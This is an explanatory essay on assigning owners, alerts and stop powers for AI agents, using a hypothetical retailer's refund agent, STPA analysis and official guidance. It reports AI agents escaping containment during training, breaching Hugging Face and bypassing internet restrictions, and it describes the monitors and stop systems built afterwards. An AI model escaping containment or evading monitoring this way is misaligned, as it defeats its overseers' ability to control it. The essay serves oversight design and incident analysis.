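A duty should be described so that anyone can tell whether it was done. "Each Monday, compare the kinds of payment the agent made last week with the filter's rules, and sign the comparison" is a better description than "Monitor the agent", because if there is no signed comparison on Tuesday, anyone can see that the duty has lapsed.

Each duty needs one owner, because everyone on a team can assume that someone else is dealing with it, as the 400 recipients of Equifax's patching email may have done. It also needs a deputy to cover the owner's absences. If each is away on 12% of working days, and their absences are unrelated, both are away on about 1.4% of days. They can bring this close to zero by not taking holidays at the same time.

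Next, the retailer checks whether each owner has the authority, information and time to carry out the duty. The reviewer has the authority to reject a refund, but she doesn't see the photographs and has 96 seconds for each case. The retailer can easily show her the photographs. To give her more time, it could release a refund automatically once the warehouse receives the returned item. If that covers 230 of the day's 300 large refunds, she has six minutes for each of the remaining 70 in a seven-hour day. But a customer could return an empty box, so someone in the warehouse must open the boxes, and the retailer must add that duty to the list.

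The table shows the result for the refund agent. The retailer's own copy would contain names and telephone numbers instead of job titles.

| Duty | Work | Owner (deputy) | What the owner needed | Vendor's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set limits | Compare the agent's actions with the filter's rules every Monday | Head of customer service (operations manager) | A weekly count of every kind of action | Gives notice of new model versions |
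| Detect | Keep alerts working for refunds, credits and replacements | Payments engineer (analyst) | Data on store credit | Watches for faults in the model |
| Interpret | Find the cause of each alert | On-call engineer (second engineer) | Access to payment records | Answers technical questions |
| Decide | Examine the evidence for large refunds and approve or reject them | Senior reviewer (second reviewer) | Photographs, and six minutes per case | None |
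| Stop | Withdraw the agent's access to payments | On-call engineer (second engineer) | Permission to act without asking | Can cut off the model |
| Notify | Tell managers, affected customers and the vendor | Operations manager (head of customer service) | A current contact list | Warns of attacks on other customers |
| Restore | Recover wrong payments and correct accounts | Finance manager (accountant) | A list of affected payments after each fault | Supplies records of the model's output |

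The vendor has a column but owns none of the seven rows, because the retailer can't direct the vendor's staff and wouldn't know if the person who sends out version notices left. If no notice arrives, the head of customer service therefore has to ask about new versions herself. She also owns the agent as a whole, so she is responsible for any problem that fits none of the rows.

### When to look again, and when to close the accounts

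The retailer's limits lapsed after launch, so the table needs a rule for when to check it. A review each January would have been too slow, because it would have found the analyst's departure and the new model months afterwards.

Reviews work better when they are tied to events. The retailer could require one whenever the vendor changes the model, the agent gains a permission or a new channel such as email, an owner changes jobs, the number of refunds doubles, or something goes wrong. The personnel department can trigger the review for a departing owner, since it already knows who is leaving. A yearly review can still catch changes that nobody reported.

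The Five Eyes agencies describe a hypothetical company that checks its purchasing agent's permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent, and an attacker who takes over a minor tool gains that agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the attacker acts through the agent's own account.

When a project ends, its owner should revoke the agent's keys, remove the agent from the registry and try one of the old keys to confirm that it fails. The agencies also recommend credentials that expire automatically when a job is complete. If the exchanges agent's key had needed renewal every 30 days, it would have stopped working by the end of July even though everyone had forgotten it.

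### Accidents as failures of control

The table shows whether each duty has an owner but not whether the owner will learn about a problem in time to act. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a way to examine this, which she describes at length in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011).

Leveson's STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats safety as a problem of control, whereas engineers have often explained an accident as a chain of events that starts when a part breaks or a person makes a mistake. In STAMP, a controller, which may be a person or a program, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses commands using a *process model*, its picture of what the process is doing. An accident can happen when that picture is wrong, even if every part works as designed. Knight Capital's router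 kept sending orders partly because it never received the information that customers' orders had been filled.

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) uses this account to look for hazards before an accident. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, showing who can command what and which feedback comes back. For every command, they consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

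- nobody gives it when it is needed
- someone gives it when it causes harm
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it ends too soon or lasts too long

Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe command, or prevent a correct command from having its effect.

For the refund agent, one loss is money paid to people who aren't owed it, and one important command is to withdraw the agent's access to payments.

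*A stop command that nobody gives.* After the vendor's summer update, the agent starts offering $15 of store credit to almost anyone who complains. It makes 400 of these offers a day, which costs $6,000. The on-call engineer's screen counts only refunds, which have fallen slightly because some customers accept the credit instead. In his process model, the agent is having a quiet week, so he sees no reason to use his power to stop it. The immediate cause is missing feedback, because his screen doesn't count store credit. That feedback is missing because nobody has compared the filter's rules with the agent's behaviour since the analyst left. Adding store credit to the screen would fix this case, but only restoring the weekly comparison would catch the next new kind of payment.

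*A stop command that comes too late.* Suppose the retailer normally pays 20 refunds an hour, averaging $60 each, and at two in the morning the corrupted returns database raises this to 120, or $7,200 an hour. By 2:10, when the on-call engineer finds the cause, the loss is about $1,200. By seven, when the head of customer service reads the engineer's email and stops the agent, it is about $36,000. The engineer knew about the problem but could not stop the agent, and no one else available at night had the duty to decide. The retailer could either give the engineer the authority to stop the agent or alert the head of customer service sooner. The completed table gives the engineer the authority.

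The other two kinds of unsafe command are stopping the agent unnecessarily and ending a stop too soon. If the engineer stops the agent over a false alarm on the busiest day of the year, thousands of customers wait for refunds they are owed. OpenAI ended a stop too soon when it resumed its tests two days after finding a serious compromise.

The Five Eyes agencies recommend STPA for AI agents because security problems often come from the way models, people and tools interact. For investigating incidents, they recommend a related method, CAST (Causal Analysis using System Theory). Neither method estimates how likely a failure is, so the retailer would still have to decide which problems to fix first. The analysis also depends on how accurate the drawing is. If nobody knows that the exchanges agent still has a key, the analysis will leave out what the agent could do with it.

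### Why the person who makes a change shouldn't approve it alone

Accountants have long separated the power to request a payment from the power to approve it. A clerk who can do both can pay herself, but if someone else must approve her requests, she needs an accomplice. The same separation guards against honest mistakes, because a programmer who misunderstands the refund policy will probably test his change against the same misunderstanding.

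At the retailer, a programmer who raises the filter's limit from $500 to $2,000 should therefore need approval from the head of customer service. Finance should handle recovery partly because the finance manager didn't approve the original refunds and has no reason to overlook a bad one. A company with two engineers can have each approve the other's changes. At a company with only one engineer, a manager can at least read a list of each week's changes.

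The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separate roles for AI agents, such as one agent that reads information and another that acts on it. They would also bar an agent from changing its own privileges or altering the logs. They suggest that several agents approve decisions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. However, several agents running on the same model wouldn't be independent checks.

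Separating duties can go too far. Suppose the retailer divides each large refund among five people. Four of them check the order, the photograph, the policy and the amount respectively, and the fifth releases the money. Important details can be lost at each handover, such as a note that the customer has already received a replacement. If this happens in 2% of handovers, it will affect about 8% of refunds, since each has four handovers. Nobody sees the whole claim either, so all five can do their jobs correctly and still refund a customer who has already received a replacement.

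The agencies give a similar example, although they recommend dividing agents by function. In their hypothetical case, separate agents plan a payment, retrieve the information and make the payment, and afterwards no one can tell which agent caused an error. Dividing the work is still sound advice, but the final result also needs an owner, and there needs to be a record of each case from start to finish.

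It also helps to separate duties unevenly. Two people should have to agree before the agent gains power, but one person should be able to take it away. If stopping the agent at night required three people who each answered the phone 80% of the time, the engineer could reach all three only about half the time.

### What official guidance asks for

The Five Eyes document groups the risks of AI agents into five categories. The table pairs each category with one of the agencies' recommendations.

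| Category | What can go wrong | A recommended measure |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity | Give each agent the minimum access for its task |
| Design and configuration | The system checks permission once, at startup, and never again | Check authorisation for every request |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, or an attacker manipulates it | Make it stop and refer uncertain cases to a person |
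| Structural | An error spreads through connected agents and tools | Isolate agents from one another |
| Accountability | Long chains of decisions hide who or what caused an outcome | Keep unified logs and assign responsibility for errors |

One of their examples is similar to the refund agent. An agent that sorts support requests relies on the permissions it received at startup. An attacker compromises an outside scheduling tool and uses it to reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

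The agencies tell organisations to define "legal accountability and risk ownership" in their policies, but leave the choice of owner to each organisation. They also say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need human approval. Their most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A $40 refund to the original card probably qualifies, but closing a customer's account seems harder to justify.

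The Australian Government goes further for its own agencies. Under an addendum on AI agents to its technical standard, agencies "must" identify what each agent is responsible for and assign human accountability for the resulting decisions, including those an agent makes alone over several steps. They must also keep a person either in the loop, approving actions, or on the loop, watching and able to intervene. The more detailed measures are mostly suggestions, such as defining accountability for data that passes to and from outside systems and documenting how staff escalate a problem. The criterion on accountability doesn't mention the time or power that the accountable person needs. An agency could therefore satisfy its wording by naming an official who has neither, though the separate requirement for effective oversight should make this harder.

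The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) addresses that weakness more directly. In a May 2026 blog post, reprinted by New Business, it says that before connecting an agent to real systems or data, organisations should settle who owns it, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. The people responsible should also be "empowered and incentivised to intervene". The incentive matters because an engineer who stops the refund agent by mistake may have to explain the lost sales, but is seldom questioned for waiting for permission. After several incidents with AI agents, the NCSC issued interim advice on August 20 that urged human oversight and tightly controlled access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Formal guidance will replace it.

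America's standards institute, NIST, is at an earlier stage. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), consists largely of questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for a single task, and how organisations should issue and revoke its keys. NIST also invited comments on auditing and non-repudiation, which means keeping evidence strong enough that nobody can later deny an action. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST plans a demonstration project. NIST's work could eventually help the retailer with forgotten keys and misleading logs, but the retailer can revoke its old keys without waiting for a standard.

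### Does naming an owner reduce harm?

The official guidance gives no measurements to support its advice on ownership. The best reason to believe it is that people often act differently once a task is clearly theirs. In *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander* (1975), the psychologist Thomas Moriarty described staged thefts of a radio on a New York beach. When the radio's owner had asked a neighbour to watch it, 95% of neighbours tried to stop the thief, compared with 20% when she had not. But the neighbours only had to watch one object for a few minutes and could see the theft happen, whereas a manager may forget a duty a few months after accepting it, and a fraudulent refund looks much like an honest one.

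Accidents such as Equifax's also give some support. But an investigator who starts from a disaster will usually find an unclear responsibility somewhere, and doesn't see the companies that had equally unclear responsibilities but no disaster.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that in a 2026 survey by Fastly, which sells security services, 43% of organisations said ownership was clear when a breach occurred and another 43% said it was not. These figures cover security breaches in general, so they don't show how many AI agents lack an owner. In the same survey, 62% said that shared responsibility improves response times. That is an opinion rather than a measurement, and each duty can still have one owner while several people share the work of a response.

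Fastly also found that half of "AI-first" organisations lacked clear accountability, compared with 23% of others, and that AI-first organisations took 6.8 months to recover from an incident, compared with 3.9 months for the others. This doesn't establish that unclear accountability slowed recovery, because the AI-first organisations may have faced harder problems. Of these organisations, 44% said that their latest incident had directly exploited AI, compared with 6% of the others. A better test would compare similar organisations with and without clear ownership.

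The retailer could easily collect better evidence about itself by counting how many Monday comparisons and payment recoveries it missed in the three months before it named owners and in the three months after. If staff still missed half of the comparisons, naming owners clearly wouldn't have worked, but the counts couldn't prove that losses had fallen.

### An owner without power

The most serious objection to naming owners is that a company may do it to have someone to blame. Fastly's survey suggests how this could happen. The chief information security officer is ultimately accountable for a breach in 73% of organisations, but may not control the IT operations teams, which help manage incidents in 69% of organisations. Almost all the organisations (94%) had changed their policies on the officer's liability. Some changes clarified the role. Others added legal protection, which may be fair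 to the officer but doesn't repair any systems.

The executives ITPro interviewed for *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* mostly favour named owners, and some share the worry. Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make says of an AI workflow that "if nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running", and the article adds that the owner must be able to change or suspend it. Donna Wilczek of Basware, which sells invoice-handling software, says accountability should follow "ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". By Wilczek's standard, the retailer's reviewer is accountable only for decisions she could really make, and whoever designed her 96-second job is accountable for the rest.

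The objection is a good reason to reject a bare list of names, but leaving duties unowned wouldn't protect the reviewer either. After a large fraud, managers would still find her name beside the approval. A written record of what she needed would help her more. Suppose she reports that she has too little time to examine photographs, and the head of customer service refuses to reduce her queue. If the retailer records the request and the refusal, the head of customer service has accepted the risk, and it is that manager's name that belongs beside any loss that follows. Infosecurity Magazine similarly suggests that when a security officer has warned of a problem and the company put off fixing it, the board should ask who accepted the risk.

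Employees should also be able to decline a duty they can't perform. When the retailer looks for someone to review account closures, the senior reviewer has no spare hours and the head of customer service doesn't know how the model identifies fraud. Neither should accept the job just so that it has an owner. The retailer should take away the agent's power to close accounts until it finds someone with the time and knowledge to review the closures.

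## How can an organisation make sure that a warning leads to action?

The retailer's on-call engineer now has permission to stop the refund agent at night. That helps only if he hears about a fault, works out what it is and acts before the loss becomes serious. A response is fast enough only if

time to detect + time to notify + time to decide + time to stop < time to serious harm.

The company should count time from when the fault begins, which may be well before any alert. It also has to decide what counts as serious harm. It should use response times from a bad night, because a response that is only just fast enough on average will often be too slow.

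### The refund agent and a faster one

Suppose the retailer considers a $10,000 loss serious. When the returns database is corrupted, the agent pays out $7,200 an hour, so the loss reaches that level after about 83 minutes. The earlier figures for that night were based on an instant alert, but suppose the alert takes 15 minutes to fire and the engineer takes five to wake up and log in.

The retailer also has a coding agent. Suppose the agent starts deleting customer records by mistake and would delete all of them within three minutes. The table gives the times in minutes.

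| | Refund agent, engineer may stop it | Refund agent, only the head of customer service may stop it | Coding agent, engineer may stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| Notify | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decide | 10 | 279 | 5 |
| Stop | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 300 | 9 |
| Time to serious harm | 83 | 83 | 3 |

With the engineer in charge, the refund fault costs about $3,700 instead of $36,000.

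The coding agent would finish deleting the records before an engineer could stop it, even if he decided instantly. Software would have to stop the agent as soon as it detected the deletions, and by then a third of the records would be gone. It would be better to hold bulk deletions for approval, or to keep a backup from which staff can restore the records. People would still decide beforehand what triggers the automatic stop, and find out afterwards whether the stop was justified.

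A company can also slow the harm down. If the retailer capped night-time refunds at $2,000 an hour, which is well above the usual $1,200, the loss would take five hours to reach $10,000. A cap works even when no one is awake, and it limits losses from faults that nobody has thought of.

### OpenAI's rules after July 2026

OpenAI rewrote its rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face, because staff had investigated earlier alerts and let the tests continue. Its August report describes monitors that read the agents' reasoning and actions and notify security and research staff of anything worrying, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes of detection. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, go at any hour to an on-call person who may end the experiment. If staff can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects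 them to pause the activity.

Under the last rule, responders need a reason to let the test run, whereas in June they would have needed a reason to stop it.

OpenAI listed its monitoring and incident-response measures under "Changes made" headings, but some did not yet exist. The company was still building software to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page, and a tool to stop all tests of a particular type at once. It also planned a protocol listing the behaviours that staff must escalate, and written rules on who can pause activity, isolate systems, tell outsiders and approve restarts like the one in July.

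| Rule | Status in August | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Notify staff within 30 minutes | A goal | An alert in September took up to 15 minutes |
| Page someone at any hour for the most severe alerts | In force | A person acknowledged the September alert after three minutes |
| Pause unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | In force, as an expectation | The September run continued for about two and a half hours after that |
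| End the test automatically if nobody answers | Planned | An automatic stop failed in September, and OpenAI then introduced a central stop system |
| Written decision rights | Planned | OpenAI published early guidelines in late September and was still writing a fuller framework |

These rules would have been fast enough in July if staff had followed them. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its newer monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. If staff had taken another 30 minutes to decide, they would still have had over a day before the breach, though the replay tested only whether the monitoring would detect the activity, not whether staff would act on the alert.

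### The alert that worked and the stop that didn't

On September 20, an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement.

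Under the August rule, staff should have paused the run within about half an hour unless they could show that the alert was false. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that, when the expected automatic stop failed to happen, people were unsure whether the run was supposed to end. Perhaps staff assumed that the run was allowed to continue because it had not stopped. If so, the human and automated controls each relied on the other. OpenAI has not said whether the responders knew of the 30-minute rule or thought it applied.

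The response took about 168 minutes, roughly 150 of them after a person had acknowledged the alert, so faster detection would have made almost no difference. Business Standard quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case, the written argument that the run was safe, assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did detect the successful attempt, but the safety case also depended on a person or an automated control stopping the run afterwards.

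OpenAI paused the training and tool use of its most capable models for 11 days. It resumed on October 1 after changing its monitoring and shutdown systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI's *Control Room* has since described a central stop system that covers every research task in which a model produces output. The system stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

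Thirty-five seconds is impressive, but it measures only the last of the four delays. In a case like September's, it is more useful that a monitor can now order the stop itself. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, a Russian-language report, explains that the software running a model requests permission from Control Room before it produces output. If a person or a monitor has stopped the task, Control Room denies the request. If Control Room fails, every request is blocked until it recovers. That last rule already applied to research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days.

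Evidence about how well this works is still thin. Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research systems, and the agents found ways to escape. The company reports that it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use without its monitors noticing. METR and Redwood Research also found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. These tests help in judging containment and detection, but they are less useful for predicting how a tired responder will handle an ambiguous alert at three in the morning, which is where the response failed in both June and September.

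### What should happen if nobody answers?

Every alert has a default outcome if nobody responds, whether or not anyone chose that outcome. If the retailer's engineer sleeps through the alert on his phone, the agent either keeps paying or stops. Trains have long had the safer default, braking automatically if the driver lets go of a pedal or handle.

Stopping is the better default when the expected harm from continuing is greater than the expected cost of a false stop. If p is the chance that an alert is real, H the harm that a stop would prevent and F the cost of a false stop, the agent should stop when

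p × H > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p > F / (F + H).

Suppose the refund alert fires at 2:15 and neither the engineer nor his deputy has answered by 2:25. If the alert is correct, the agent will pay out another $33,000 by 7:00. If it is false, stopping the agent will delay about 92 refunds until morning, which costs $460 at $5 each for complaints and staff time. The agent should therefore stop if more than about 1.4% of such alerts are correct.

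An alert for refunds at six times the normal rate would almost certainly pass this test. The control that produced 1,000 false alarms for nine real problems would fail, because fewer than 1% of its alerts were real. The retailer shouldn't let every flag stop the agent.

On the busiest shopping day, a false stop of the same length might affect 5,000 customers and cost $25,000. The agent should then stop only if at least 43% of alerts are real. Staff are at their desks on such a day, though, so the default would rarely matter. It might make sense for the agent to stop by default at night and wait for a person during working hours.

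False stops also do harm that this sum leaves out. Staff who have restarted the agent ten times for nothing may raise the alert's threshold or switch the alert off. Uber's engineers suppressed emergency braking partly because they feared false alarms. A thief could also trigger the alert on purpose, to disrupt a competitor or to make staff stop trusting it.

The least disruptive remedy is to stop only part of what the agent does. The retailer could hold the agent's payments but let it keep answering questions, so that a false alarm would delay payments by a few hours and nobody would have to restart anything. OpenAI can use a stricter default in research because no customer is waiting for the output. Monitoring also costs money to run, even if it never stops anything. OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a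 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

### When stopping is dangerous

Some systems can't just stop. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected because its speed data was no longer reliable. This precaution suddenly gave the pilots a hard task they had not been doing, flying by hand at high altitude. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

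A device that delivers insulin automatically has a similar problem. If it stops altogether, the patient can become seriously ill within hours. Falling back to a fixed rate that a doctor set in advance is safer.

Office software can have this problem in a milder form. Suppose the retailer's coding agent is moving orders from an old database to a new one. If the engineer stops the agent after it has deleted an order from the old database but before it has written that order to the new one, the order is lost. The agent should finish moving the current order, or undo the move, and then stop.

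The retailer therefore needs to write down what "stopped" means for each agent and who takes over its work. This is easy for the refund agent, since customers can wait until morning. If an agent cannot be stopped safely, a fast alert is of little use, and the company should reconsider whether to run it. An agent that is dangerous to stop and can do serious harm within minutes needs strict limits before it starts.

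### Planting false cases

The easiest way to find out whether people notice problems is to plant some. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which an X-ray machine adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener misses the weapon, she sees a message that she missed it. If she reports it, she learns that it was a test. If she reports something when the machine has added nothing, she knows that she must search the bag.

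The practice makes sense partly because people miss things they seldom see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

In follow-up experiments, reported in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that people were mostly becoming less willing to say that a target was there, not worse at seeing it. Several attempts to correct this failed, but a short burst of practice with many targets and immediate feedback worked, and people kept doing better when targets were rare again. This is encouraging for planted cases, although people who are more willing to report a threat will also report more harmless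 bags. Real bombs are so rare that no airport can directly measure whether planted ones help screeners to catch them.

The results are harder to use for judging individuals. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (2005), Hofer and Schwaninger recommended pooling data over time to get a large enough sample, using a large and representative library of threats, and adjusting for the difficulty of each image, since a screener who was shown harder images could otherwise look careless.

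The retailer would face the same problem of small samples. Suppose it plants 30 false refund claims and the senior reviewer catches all of them. If she missed 10% of false claims on average, her chance of catching all 30 would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Even a perfect score therefore only just rules out a miss rate of 10% at 95% confidence, and doesn't rule out one of 9%.

To show that she misses less than 1%, she would have to catch about 300 planted claims in a row. At one each working day, that would take more than a year. The retailer could collect enough results sooner by pooling those of several reviewers, but a reviewer who misses a lot might then go unnoticed in the average.

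Planted claims also have to look like real fraud. If they all come from customers called "Test", reviewers will soon catch every one of them, and the score won't show how well they catch real fraud. Staff should know that the company plants claims, but not which ones or when. Someone must also make sure that a planted claim never leads to a real payment, and that duty belongs in the table too.

### Drills, second looks and a limit on the queue

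Planted claims test the reviewer but not the steps between an alert and a stop. If there are four steps and each works 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four will work only about 66% of the time. A company that tests each step separately would see four good results and might not notice that the whole process fails about a third of the time.

A drill tests the steps together. One night a quarter, the retailer could feed a harmless fault into a copy of the refund agent without warning the engineer, and time how long he takes to detect it, decide what to do and withdraw the copy's access to payments. Some drills should happen when he is on holiday, so that his deputy has to respond. Others should deliberately break the automatic stop, to see whether anybody notices and stops the agent by hand. Such a drill might have exposed the confusion OpenAI had in September.

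The retailer should occasionally stop the real agent too, at a quiet hour, because the copy may differ from it in an important way. The retailer would also learn how long a restart takes.

Planted cases and drills only test for problems that someone has thought of. If nobody had realised that photographs went unchecked, nobody would have planted a claim with a photograph from the internet. A second review of randomly chosen cases can find errors that no one expected. A second reviewer who judges five of the day's 70 large refunds, without seeing the first decisions, spends half an hour a day and covers about 100 cases a month. If 2% of approvals are wrong, she could find about two wrong approvals a month. She will still miss errors caused by the refund policy itself, because both reviewers follow it.

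None of this lasts if the queue can grow without limit. The senior reviewer can handle 70 refunds a day at six minutes each. On the day after a big sale, 140 might arrive, and if she has to finish them all, she has only three minutes for each. With a workload limit, the 71st refund waits until the next day or goes to someone else. Delays annoy customers, which gives managers a reason to hire another reviewer. If she works faster instead, managers see no sign of the shortage.

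### Testing whether a reviewer can refuse

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to give a person control when she cannot in practice judge independently. It proposes that organisations stop counting completed reviews and instead test whether the reviewer has enough time, the original evidence, the expertise to interpret it, the authority to refuse, and protection if she does.

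| Condition | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Time | Measure minutes per case on the busiest day of the month |
| Evidence | Check that the photograph and the customer's history open on her screen |
| Expertise | Give her old cases to which the answer is now known |
| Power to refuse | Count how many of her rejections a manager reversed, and ask whether rejections hurt her performance rating |

The last one is the most original and probably the most neglected. A reviewer with plenty of time and good evidence may still approve a doubtful refund if every rejection means an argument with the sales team, and training would not fix that.

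Kasneci and Kasneci also suggest figures an organisation could track, including average review time, the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, and how often they overrule the system or escalate a case. I would trust the planted-error rate most. Review time is weak evidence, since the students who checked circuit boards after a robot spent as long on each board as the others and still missed more. A target for overruling would be harmful if it led reviewers to reject good refunds to meet it.

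Kasneci and Kasneci make this proposal in what they call a perspective piece, without trial data. They did not measure how common fictional oversight is or compare organisations that run such tests with those that don't. The separate conditions are well chosen and each is easy to check, but it is unknown whether checking them prevents harm.

### Looking for the missing duty first

After an incident, it is more productive to start by asking which duty went undone than by asking who made the mistake. An investigator who starts by looking for the person who made the mistake will usually find someone, often the last person to touch the system, and may then stop looking. She can instead take the seven duties in turn and ask who was supposed to perform each one, what that person knew at the time and what they had the power to do.

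For OpenAI's September incident, this would mean first asking why the responders were unsure whether to stop the run, and then asking who should have stopped it. If the rule was unclear, or the screen didn't show that the automatic stop had failed, disciplining the responders would not fix the problem, because anyone else in their place would probably have hesitated too.

Holding back on blame also has a practical purpose, because people hide mistakes they expect to be punished for. To address this, American aviation has since 1976 let pilots and others report errors in confidence to NASA, which does not enforce the rules. Someone who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that AI deployers likewise collect reports of near misses, which cause no harm and would otherwise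 go unrecorded.

The objection to such reviews is that they weaken accountability. Careless people have less reason to change if no one faces consequences for a mistake. Senior managers may also like a process that concludes "the system failed", because they designed the system and would escape personal blame. A customer who lost money may reasonably want a person to answer for it.

This objection is right about reviews that never consider individuals, but a review can look for the missing duty first and still assign blame later. This order often makes blame fairer and shifts it to more senior people. A useful test is whether another competent person in the same position would probably have done the same. The reviewer with 96 seconds passes easily. Uber's operator fails because most people in her seat would not have streamed a television programme, but the same review would also have examined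 why her managers rarely watched the videos.

It helps if the people who investigate an incident are not the ones who decide on punishment. The NTSB investigated the Uber crash to find its causes and left legal blame to prosecutors and courts. A small company can't separate the two roles as fully, but it can at least have someone other than the engineer's manager run the review.

The review should end with a list of repairs, each with an owner and a date. If the retailer's review finds that nobody recovers double payments, and the finance manager accepts that job but does nothing for six months, a second weekend of double payments is her fault.
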